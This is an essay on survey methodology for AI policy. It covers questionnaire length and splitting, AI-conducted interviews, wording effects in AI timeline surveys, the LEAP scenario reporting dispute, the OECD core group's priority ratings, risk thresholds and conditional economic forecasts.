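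Conditional forecasts have the same effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for low, middle and high estimates of US economic growth, both overall and if AI progress is rapid. They also asked for a middle estimate for slow progress and another for moderate progress. That made eight numbers for each of two dates, and growth was one of 14 economic outcomes.

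In that study, 401 members of the public gave probabilities for the AI scenarios, but the results for labour force participation in 2050 include only 258 of them. The number of experts fell much less, from 121 to 109. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, although the study also checked forecasts for coherence and filtered the data.

Organisers can shorten a survey by making its categories broader, but then the answers are less precise. Saeri and colleagues grouped companies that supply data and companies that supply computing power together as "infrastructure providers". The experts' comments suggested that the two have different responsibilities, but the ratings can't show this difference. A single responsibility score also combined who is able to act, who ought to act and who causes the harm. The team writes that finer risk categories would have required more effort from experts than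 a three-round study could sustain.

The OECD faced a similar choice between detail and length. Its "importance" rating combined how large an effect would be with how likely it was, so a likely nuisance could get the same score as an unlikely disaster. Some members also wanted funding and adoption rated separately. One more scale would have added 131 ratings to a survey that members already thought might be too long for outsiders.

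### Ways to ask each person less

A split questionnaire gives each person a random selection of the questions. If $n$ people each answer $k$ questions out of $Q$, each question gets about

$$\frac{nk}{Q}$$

answers, and its margin of error is $\sqrt{Q/k}$ times as wide as if everybody had answered it. Grace and colleagues gave each researcher four of 39 tasks, which makes the margin about three times as wide. With 2,778 respondents they could afford that. A core group of 65 would get about seven answers per task.

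Splitting also makes it harder to see how one person's answers fit together. The expected number of people who answer both of any two questions is

$$n\times\frac{k(k-1)}{Q(Q-1)}$$

In Grace and colleagues' survey, about 22 of the 2,778 respondents would have been asked about any given pair of tasks, if every combination of four tasks was equally likely. Such a survey can show when researchers expect AI to write a hit song and when they expect it to fold laundry, but little about whether the same people expect both early. Researchers usually address this by asking everyone a few central questions and splitting the rest among respondents.

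Saeri and colleagues routed risks by expertise, which let people skip subjects they didn't know but left one risk with only 34 raters. If the team had instead given each of its 272 experts six risks at random, each expert would have supplied 228 numbers and every risk would have had about 68 raters, but many of them would have been guessing.

The drawback of routing, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, is that different people rate different risks, and specialists in a risk may be unusually worried about it. They also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, and people's excessive reliance on AI came eighth out of 24. It came 20th for severity, which only experts who claimed knowledge of it rated. The two questions measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that routing distorted the ranking. Still, asking everyone a short question takes little time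 and can show where to look for distortion.

In a study with several rounds, organisers can carry over participants' earlier answers so that participants only have to enter changes. Saeri and colleagues did this to reduce the burden on their experts, but it also makes keeping an answer easier than rethinking it.

A two-stage design combines a short, wide survey with a few long interviews. Suppose 300 experts spend ten minutes each on a form and split into two camps, and the organisers then interview six people from each camp for an hour each. This takes 62 hours of experts' time, compared with 300 hours for interviewing everyone. A reason that 30% of a camp share has an 88% chance of coming up in at least one of the six interviews, but a reason that 10% share has only a 47% chance. Six interviews are also too few to measure how common a reason is, so the organisers would have to go back to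 the 300 with a list of reasons to tick to find that out.

The first stage can't be fully anonymous if the organisers want to contact people again, and this may put off civil servants and company staff. Making contact details optional solves most of this, although the people who give them may be the ones most eager to talk.

LEAP's organisers have used the stages in the opposite order. They asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then built a forecasting question for the next survey from the most common answers. This suits a core group that doesn't yet know what the options are.

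### Interviews conducted by AI

Until recently, only a person could ask follow-up questions, so interviewing hundreds of experts was too expensive for most advisory bodies. Language models can now conduct many interviews at once. The evidence on these interviews so far comes from students and the general public, so a core group would have to guess how well it applies to experts.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI system or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. The AI and the human interviewers used the same guide, which covered how students seek help with their studies.

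| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text from each student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

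The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time. The differences in answer length and specificity could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on specificity. The researchers set a maximum of 44 questions, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached, so the number of questions partly reflects that limit.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read each answer and write the next question, while the AI took three. Over 14 questions, the human interviewers' delays add up to nine minutes, about a third of the interview. Phone interviews don't have such long pauses, so the AI's advantage over a person interviewing by phone would probably be much smaller.

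In a larger study, *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) analysed spoken and typed AI interviews with 571 people in Germany about migration. The interviews lasted around ten minutes, and each person then filled in a standard survey on the same subject.

The interviews revealed differences that the ratings did not show. Supporters of two parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, were only about a point apart on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration. But social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said about migration, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. CFR's researchers lacked this kind of information when they had to guess why experts disagreed about the concentration of AI.

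The study also lost many people, and its final sample was 55% of the 1,039 it had assigned to an interview. For about a quarter, the researchers couldn't match the interview to the survey because people had to type in an identification number, which is easy to fix. Others gave up, especially if they had to speak without the option to type. Those who spoke produced 609 words on average, compared with 300 for those who typed. Typed answers also got shorter after about the tenth exchange.

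Most people thought the interview captured their views much better than the survey did, but many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, particularly those who had typed. People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview. An organiser who wants busy experts to come back should therefore offer the choice and keep typed interviews short.

Neither study used the best AI available. Guven and colleagues ran a small model on their own computers, and on the first day it repeated questions and produced long, irrelevant passages, so they discarded four interviews. A stronger model would presumably do better, but switching models isn't always simple. When Wuttke and colleagues tried a newer model with their existing instructions, it asked too many follow-up questions and made the interviews far too long, so they went back to the older one.

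Changing models halfway through would also give some experts a different interviewer from the rest. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents a platform for AI-run interviews, warns that researchers often have little control over how an AI words its questions, which makes answers harder to compare. Guven and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the main questions fixed and letting the AI write mostly follow-ups.

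Confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle with AI experts than with students. An employee of one AI company may not want to discuss its plans with a model run by a competitor. Running a model on the organiser's own computers avoids this. Guven and colleagues' results suggest that even a weak model can conduct a usable interview.

An analyst could manage the reading for a larger survey. If 300 experts each spoke for ten minutes and said as much as the German participants, they would produce about 183,000 words. Reading those would take roughly 12 hours, which seems a good use of two days.

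I would still have a person interview the dozen experts who matter most. Guven and colleagues recommend expert human interviewers wherever resources allow, and Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier research in which such interviewers got richer material than AI did.

### How wording changes the answer

Experts who are puzzled by a question on a form can't ask what it means, as they could in an interview. They have to guess, and the organisers may never find out that they guessed differently.

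One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was harm to the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale included AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the human rights column. When rating responsibility, some experts thought about harm to AI systems and others about harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts, which wasted much of the time experts had spent on it.

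Testing the form on a few people first catches some of these problems. Before the survey, the team had six experts think aloud while they used the severity scale. The pilot showed that $10 billion in losses was too low a threshold for "catastrophic", so the team raised it to $100 billion. But the team didn't change the $10 billion upper limit of the level below, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level.

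Wording made a much larger difference in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. In 2023, respondents' forecast was 2116 for machines taking over every occupation, but 2047 for machines doing every task. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. The years by which respondents saw a 10% chance differed too in the 2023 survey, at 2037 for occupations and 2027 for tasks.

The two versions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have imagined companies replacing their staff, although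 the question asked only whether machines could do the work. Giving half the respondents the occupation question without the examples would show how much the examples affect the answers.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions. This makes sense only if respondents thought both questions described the same event, because otherwise the combined date is not a forecast of either event.

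Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines outperforming people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The researchers don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date of 2047 depends partly on that decision.

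The answer format can have an enormous effect on estimates for very unlikely events. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in" some number and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A core group should be wary of comparing small probabilities from surveys that used different formats.

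One advantage of a large sample is that organisers can measure the effect of wording by giving each version of a question to hundreds of people. A dozen interviews would help explain why people read a question differently, but could not show how much the difference changes the average answer.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In November 2025, critics on an online forum objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a question from LEAP's first survey. The question included about three and a half pages describing scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

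The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability $p$. If it happens, the panelist expects a share $a$ of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, a share $b$ will choose it anyway. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses, the best answer is the expected share:

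$$pa+(1-p)b$$

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, with $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 15%, should answer 22.5%. Someone who thinks it is 25% likely, with $a$ at 80% and $b$ at 4%, should answer 23%. The answers are almost the same, but the second person thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the first does.

Panelists may not have done this calculation. At least one, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead, though nobody can tell how many did. If many did, the institute's first description was closer to what they meant than the question was.

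The critics also complained that the first report left out the words "best matching", since a scenario can be the closest of three without being accurate. One critic thought the slow scenario assumed far too much progress to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. One of LEAP's researchers replied that some people had said the slow scenario had already come true. If respondents disagreed this much about the present, their forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare.

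The institute accepted the point about votes and probabilities. By early December it had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying that nobody could otherwise score the forecasts and that its main findings also rested on several other questions. The critics agreed that the problem affected only one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

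Karger and colleagues used a different version in their survey of economists and other groups, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often. The answers are probabilities, but they still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Respondents also saw the average answers from LEAP's first survey, which may have influenced their own.

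One critic suggested asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is, then adding a separate question, which organisers can score, about the panel. LEAP's researchers had worried that longer questions would burden respondents, and had tested and dropped a section on what AI could already do. But the direct question would have added only three numbers to a survey that took the median expert 44 minutes.

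## How survey results enter policy analysis

Analysts usually turn a survey's results into another form, such as a list of priorities, a set of scenarios or one figure in a longer report, before a minister sees them. The choices they make in doing so can matter as much as the experts' answers. The OECD's survey of its own core group is a useful example because the organisation published notes on most of the steps.

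### From ratings to a list of priorities

The group's members scored each of 131 risks, benefits and policy options from 0 to 10 on importance and actionability. For importance, the OECD asked how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. A 2 meant marginal importance, a 6 meant "an important issue, but not among the most important", and a 10 meant the most important issue. For actionability, members judged how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful, and a 10 meant near certainty that they could almost entirely solve the problem or secure the benefit.

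Members were told to assume that political will exists when they answered the actionability question. A high score therefore means that a measure would work if governments wanted it, but doesn't measure whether they ever will. RAND's panel and the European Policy Delphi came closer to measuring this, with questions about what was feasible or likely.

OECD staff plotted the average scores on a chart with four quadrants. These are the final names:

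| | Lower actionability | Higher actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher importance** | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunities |
| **Lower importance** | Not high priority | Nice to haves |

Staff originally called the policy opportunities "low-hanging fruit" and the items at the bottom left "not worth it". The new names are better, since a risk that scores low for importance may still be worth some effort. But any names make the boundaries look firmer than they are. If 40 members rate an item and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average has a margin of error of about 0.8. An item less than a point from the dividing line could easily fall on the other side if a slightly different group rated it.

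An average can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. Staff therefore calculated each item's variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Here are four ways in which 20 members could produce an average of 6:

| Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 give 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 give 4 and 10 give 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 give 7 and 4 give 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 give 2 and 10 give 10 | 6 | 16 |

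In the last row, half the panel thinks the item is marginal and the other half thinks nothing matters more. A policy paper that called it "important, but not among the most important" would misreport the views of all 20 people. The variance of 16 indicates disagreement, but variance can't distinguish the two middle rows, where one panel has two equal camps and the other has a large majority with four dissenters. A small bar chart of the scores would show the difference.

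### From priorities to scenarios

Staff then took the top 20% of items by importance, about 26 of the 131, and kept those that also scored in the upper half of the actionability scale. They used these to describe desirable and undesirable futures, which became the starting point for a scenario exercise in November 2023.

This filter fits badly with members' request, made at the same meeting, that nobody read low actionability as low priority. An item with 9.5 for importance and 4.8 for actionability could not enter the scenarios, although it might be what governments need to prepare for. Staff used the filter because they wanted the scenarios to show which policies would steer towards good futures, and an item that governments can barely influence doesn't help much with that. The item that split the panel between 2 and 10 would probably have dropped out too, since an average of 6 is unlikely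 to reach the top fifth.

Members also noticed that people tend to favour what they already know. They thought this might explain why AI safety scored highly and why risks were rated somewhat more important than benefits. If staff had ranked all the items together for the final report, benefits could have ended up low on the list for that reason alone. The OECD instead chose ten risks, ten benefits and ten policy priorities.

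That report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out on 14 November 2024, 15 months after the survey opened. By then the OECD counted 125 items instead of 131, with five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. Members had commented on a draft, and the working party of national delegates was due to review it before publication.

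Much of the early list is still recognisable in the final one. The table matches the undesirable futures from September 2023, by subject, with the risks and priorities that the OECD later set out in a summary, the OECD's *AI’s potential futures*:

| Undesirable future, September 2023 | Closest risk in the final report | Closest policy priority |
|---|---|---|
| Competition drives a race to the bottom on safety | Competitive race dynamics | Mitigate race dynamics |
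| AI concentrates power in harmful ways | Excessive power concentration | Prevent excessive power concentration |
| Malicious actors frequently misuse AI | Cyber threats; manipulation and disinformation | Restrict or prohibit harmful uses |
| No technical tools for safe and ethical AI | Misaligned objectives | Invest in AI safety research |
| No governance of high-risk models | Governments unable to keep up with technology | Manage risks across an AI system's life |
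| Benefits go to a select few | Worse inequality | Prepare the workforce for disruption |

The other three risks were disasters in critical systems, invasive surveillance and opacity. The other priorities were clearer liability rules, disclosure by developers, a stronger civil society and policies aimed at specific benefits, ranging from faster scientific discovery to better jobs.

The match suggests the survey may have contributed to the final list, but doesn't show how much. The OECD also drew on its own research and the group's discussions, and most people writing about AI policy in 2023 would have listed race dynamics and concentrated power. A stronger test would be to compare the final list with one staff had written before seeing any scores.

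The report also reviewed what governments were already doing and where gaps remained. Officials need this information before they can act on a ranking. For example, if liability scores 9 but ten countries are already rewriting their liability laws, an official's time may be better spent on a policy that scores 7 and that nobody has started.

### The Global Strategy Group and Hypermind

The survey's scenarios had reached senior officials a month before the report appeared. The OECD's Global Strategy Group met on 15 and 16 October 2024, with Canada and Greece as co-chairs, to discuss the future of global AI governance. Michael Schönstein, a co-chair of the core group, said in November that the core group's scenarios had been a key input to the meeting. The OECD (2024) reports that the discussions "helped shape the strategic direction" of its work on AI.

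It is hard to trace any individual rating through to the meeting's four scenarios. The OECD (2024) built them mainly from a two-by-two grid, with safety and responsibility on one side and inclusion and access on the other. In the best scenario, governments achieve both; in the worst, they achieve neither; and in the other two, they pursue one at the expense of the other. The core group's concerns about dangerous models and unevenly shared benefits fit this grid well, but so would the views of many other groups, since the OECD describes the two dimensions as the main strands of the global debate.

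Participants at the same meeting received the results of the OECD's forecasting exercise with Hypermind. In September 2023, a member of the core group had pointed out that the survey covered AI's impact but not its speed, and staff promised forecasting work that would focus more on time horizons. In June 2024, the plan was still to compare the group's probabilities with those of superforecasters, and members were to receive invitations in July.

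The result seems to have differed from the plan. According to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, the company forecast AI's risks and opportunities up to 2030 by combining the answers of its champion forecasters with those of an AI forecasting tool. The OECD published the results in its *Futures of Global AI Governance* report for the strategy group. Hypermind doesn't mention forecasts from the core group, so it is unclear whether the comparison with experts took place.

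If the OECD didn't compare the forecasts of government advisers with those of people with good forecasting records, it missed the more interesting half of the experiment. A comparison would have shown governments whether their advisers were more worried, and on which subjects. At least someone can check the forecasts within a few years, in 2030. The OECD described the exercise as a test of whether the method was useful for AI governance, and publishing a score in 2030 would be a good way to finish that test.

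### Comparison with a risk threshold

A government that already has a limit for some kind of risk can compare expert estimates with that limit. Saeri and colleagues make this comparison using their Delphi study of 272 experts. They write that under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory measures. Their panel's average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, assuming governments and companies did nothing new.

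They are much more cautious in their notes, where they describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. They add that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%. False information, one of their top five risks, is already close to that level, with an average of 12.8% and a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of experts.

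Whether the warning holds depends mostly on how wrong the experts could be and how low the threshold should be. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. If the experts' figures were ten times too high, the largest, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, would become 2.15%, and all 24 risks would fall well below 10%.

But 10% over five years is a very generous limit for an event that kills a million people, since it allows one about every 48 years. If a government would accept one only every thousand years, its five-year limit would be 0.5%, and the risk from dangerous capabilities would still be more than four times that after the correction. A defender of the study can therefore argue that its conclusion holds even if the percentages are inaccurate. That is a good argument about mass deaths, but it is weak for the study's other forms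 of catastrophe, which include a financial loss of $100 billion, because governments tolerate losses of that size fairly often.

The list of 18 risks also invites readers to add them up. If the risks were independent, and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%$$

If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one occurring would be only 21.5%, the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask respondents for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are likely to be correlated. A government that sets a limit on total risk therefore can't use these results to tell whether the limit has been exceeded.

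The difference between the study's two scenarios is hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis because the study didn't specify the policies involved. Pragmatic measures lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 9.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that reduction is worth $9.5 billion, but an analyst can't compare this with the cost of unspecified measures. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on particular numbers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The results can therefore help a government decide which risks to look at first, but not which measures to fund.

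Even if experts' probabilities were perfect, someone would still have to choose how much risk to accept. When the OECD discussed its thresholds survey with the core group in November 2024, some members distinguished the level of a risk, which is an empirical question, from tolerance of it, which is a normative one. One comparison was with speed limits. Engineers can estimate how many more people die at 130 kilometres an hour than at 110, but they can't determine from that estimate how many deaths a faster journey is worth. Respondents to the survey broadly agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

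### Conditional forecasts

Budget officials need one set of growth figures for next year's plan, but they also need to know what to do if AI makes those figures badly wrong. An average forecast provides the figures but hides the outcomes that would require a different plan.

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the US economy, first as they expected it to be and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. They got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour for at least five of them. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents still had to judge how quickly businesses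 would use it and whether laws would limit its use.

These are the median forecasts for annual economic growth, averaged over five-year periods:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
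| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues put the typical official or private medium-run forecast of annual economic growth at 2.0%. After five years, growth of 2.5% would leave the economy about 2.5% larger than that forecast implies, and growth of 3.3% would leave it about 6.5% larger. Tax revenue would presumably differ by a similar proportion, so a finance ministry has good reason to look at both columns.

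The overall forecasts look unexciting because most respondents thought rapid progress unlikely. If $p_k$ is the probability of scenario $k$ and $g_k$ is the expected growth under it, a consistent forecaster's overall expectation is

$$g=\sum_k p_k\,g_k$$

On average, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. Their median growth forecasts were 3.3% in that case and 2.5% overall, which implies an average of about 2.4% across the other two scenarios. The possibility of rapid progress therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall forecast. Both results are approximate because the calculation treats medians as averages. A reader who sees only the overall forecast might conclude that economists expect little from AI, and miss that many of them expect more if it improves very fast.

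In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth. Economists were also much less certain of their forecasts in this scenario. Their median low and high estimates for growth in the late 2040s were 1% and 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth falling below the low estimate and the same chance of it exceeding the high one.

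Conditional answers can also show what experts disagree about. Imagine two pairs of economists who all expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. In both pairs, one person forecasts 2.5% overall and the other 3.5%:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 20% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| | 20% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Second pair | 10% | 7% | 2.5% |
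| | 30% | 7% | 3.5% |

The second pair disagree about AI, but the first pair disagree about economics, so better measurement of AI systems would not settle their dispute. Most of the surveyed experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was also about economics. Karger and colleagues contrast this finding with the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, a government that wants to narrow the range of forecasts should spend more on studying how firms adopt AI and not expect the next benchmark result to help much.

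Conditional forecasts are easy to misuse when judging policies. Suppose a survey asks what labour force participation will be if Congress creates a job guarantee. An expert may well give a low number, because Congress would probably do so only after millions of people had lost their jobs. An official could then wrongly conclude that job guarantees reduce employment. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking how much each of six policies would change growth and participation, both overall and in the rapid scenario. They asked separately whether people supported each policy.

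The sample is a weaker point. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, about 3%, and some of those didn't meet the entry criteria. Just 35% of the economists were from North America, although the policies were American. The researchers reweighted the economists by continent and experience, which shifted the long-run labour force forecasts somewhat but not enough to change the overall findings.

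### Citation in official assessments

Most surveys reach governments less directly, through citations in official assessments. The most prominent is the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the first AI safety summit called for an independent scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. A team of researchers writes it, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. Bengio's team also collected feedback from civil society and industry for the first full report, which came out in early 2025.

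Outsiders therefore contribute mainly by reviewing the report and by writing work that it cites. Some outside work reached the 2026 edition through the OECD. According to a note published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues "contributed empirical foresight" to the report's assessment. Bengio was also one of the nine experts behind that paper, so an expectation that appears in both documents doesn't represent two independent opinions.

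The United Nations set up a second body of this kind in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them. Their job is to synthesise existing research in a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. That research can include surveys of experts. The panel's predecessor, the High-level Advisory Body, went further and had its own survey, the pulse check, run during its work.

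People who never open a survey may still see its results cited, but the qualifications tend to get lost. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament saw roughly a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. That was the median for the AI experts, while the median for the superforecasters was 0.38%. An official who cites the Delphi study for the 3% figure would be getting the tournament result secondhand and would have no reason to suspect a second figure. A core group can guard against this by printing a sentence that others can safely copy, stating who was surveyed, what they were asked and the spread of their answers.

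National governments sometimes consult experts while writing a report instead of surveying them. GO-Science, the British government's science office, consulted over 70 people from industry, academia and policy for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which it prepared in time for the November 2023 summit. It acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives because it worked quickly. It also deliberately left out favourable scenarios, so the set is not a guide to how likely a good outcome is. GO-Science has since updated the scenarios with other parts of government and outside experts, and wants departments to share them as a common baseline. This is a deeper kind of uptake than a citation, because if a transport ministry and a health ministry both plan around the same four scenarios, the experts' judgments affect documents that never mention the experts.

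### Whether experts should rank policies

Any ranking of policies, including the OECD's list of ten policy priorities, requires predicting what each policy will do and deciding which results matter more. Experts may be better than other people at predicting the results, but they have no obvious authority to decide which ones matter more.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the two tasks come apart. All the experts on a panel agree on the effects:

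| Policy | Change in national income | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.3% | +0.2 million |
| Job guarantee | −0.5% | +3 million |

The job guarantee costs 0.8% of national income more than retraining and provides 2.8 million more jobs. Someone should prefer it only if they would give up more than about 0.29% of national income for a million jobs. If 70% of the panel ranks retraining first, that ranking reflects the panel's values. More research would not change it, and a parliament with different values could reject it without making a factual mistake.

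The real survey, by Karger and colleagues, has a similar divide. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for AI, 37.4% a universal basic income, and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted and the broad measures. A politician could conclude that the public is ignorant or that economists are narrow-minded, but the right interpretation depends on whether the two groups expected different effects. Evidence could bring them closer if, for example, the public thought a job guarantee would cost little and economists thought it would be ruinous, but not if both groups expected the same effects.

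Some members of the OECD's group wanted a clear separation between reports on the science of AI and reports on policy responses. The UN panel's non-prescriptive mandate is based on the same idea. A body that makes no recommendations can keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation, and its experts don't have to present their preferences as findings.

Surveys never fully separate facts from values, though. Karger and colleagues had to choose which six policies and two outcomes to ask about. They chose national income and participation as the outcomes, but somebody who cares most about dignity at work might have chosen neither. The OECD's importance score also reflected values, even though it looked like a measurement, because respondents were asked what governments should focus on. Dropping the policy questions would not remove values from a survey, and might only make them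 harder to see.

A practical argument for asking experts about policy is that ministers will seek their opinions anyway, and other people can at least inspect a survey. Besides their values, experts on regulation often bring knowledge about a policy, such as whether anyone could enforce it.

It seems better to ask about predicted effects and personal support in separate questions, and to report support by group. A core group should avoid merging the answers into a single score, because nobody could separate them afterwards. If the OECD repeated its survey, it could ask how likely a risk is, how much harm it would do, how much a given policy would reduce the risk, and only then what governments should do first. These extra questions would make the form much longer, so it would have to cover far fewer than 131 items.

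### Decisions that a survey changed

Clear cases of a survey of AI experts changing a government's decision are very hard to find. Among the best available is the OECD's statement that the strategy group's discussions shaped its direction, which concerns a meeting that used scenarios based partly on a survey. Karger and colleagues thank staff at the Congressional Budget Office, which produces the official forecasts that Congress uses, for their comments at a seminar. This shows that relevant staff heard the results, but not that the results changed a forecast.

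Even the OECD's core group didn't simply follow its own ranking. One of the ten priorities in the November 2024 report was to prohibit harmful uses of AI, or draw "red lines". On the day the report came out, the group considered projects for 2025 on red lines, agentic AI and safe design. It settled instead on scenarios, because members thought the group had a comparative advantage in them. The sub-groups that followed took up scenarios and agentic AI. That may have been sensible, since a very important topic can still be a bad use of a particular group's time, especially if several other organisations are already working on it.

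Forecasting has perhaps come closest to reaching officials who have to act. Hypermind reports that the Swedish government has run a platform called Glimt since 2025 to support Ukraine's defence. Ukrainian government analysts ask the questions, and more than 20,000 people supply forecasts and reasons. The topic isn't AI, and the company has an interest in advertising its success. But Glimt usefully differs from most expert surveys on AI because the people who want the answers choose the questions.

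Surveys may influence policy even though there are few known cases. A decision usually has many causes, and officials rarely write down which document changed their mind. Meetings under the Chatham House Rule leave even less evidence. A survey may also persuade a minister to keep a plan they were about to drop, which would produce no visible change. But an official who has already decided can cite whichever survey agrees, and to outsiders this looks the same as influence.

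A core group could produce better evidence with little extra work by writing down, before it sends out a questionnaire, what it intends to recommend and which results would change that recommendation. For example, it might plan to recommend reporting rules based on computing power, and agree to reconsider if more than 40% of respondents outside the private sector oppose them. If no possible result would change the recommendation, the group would find that out before taking up the experts' time, and could ask them a different question.
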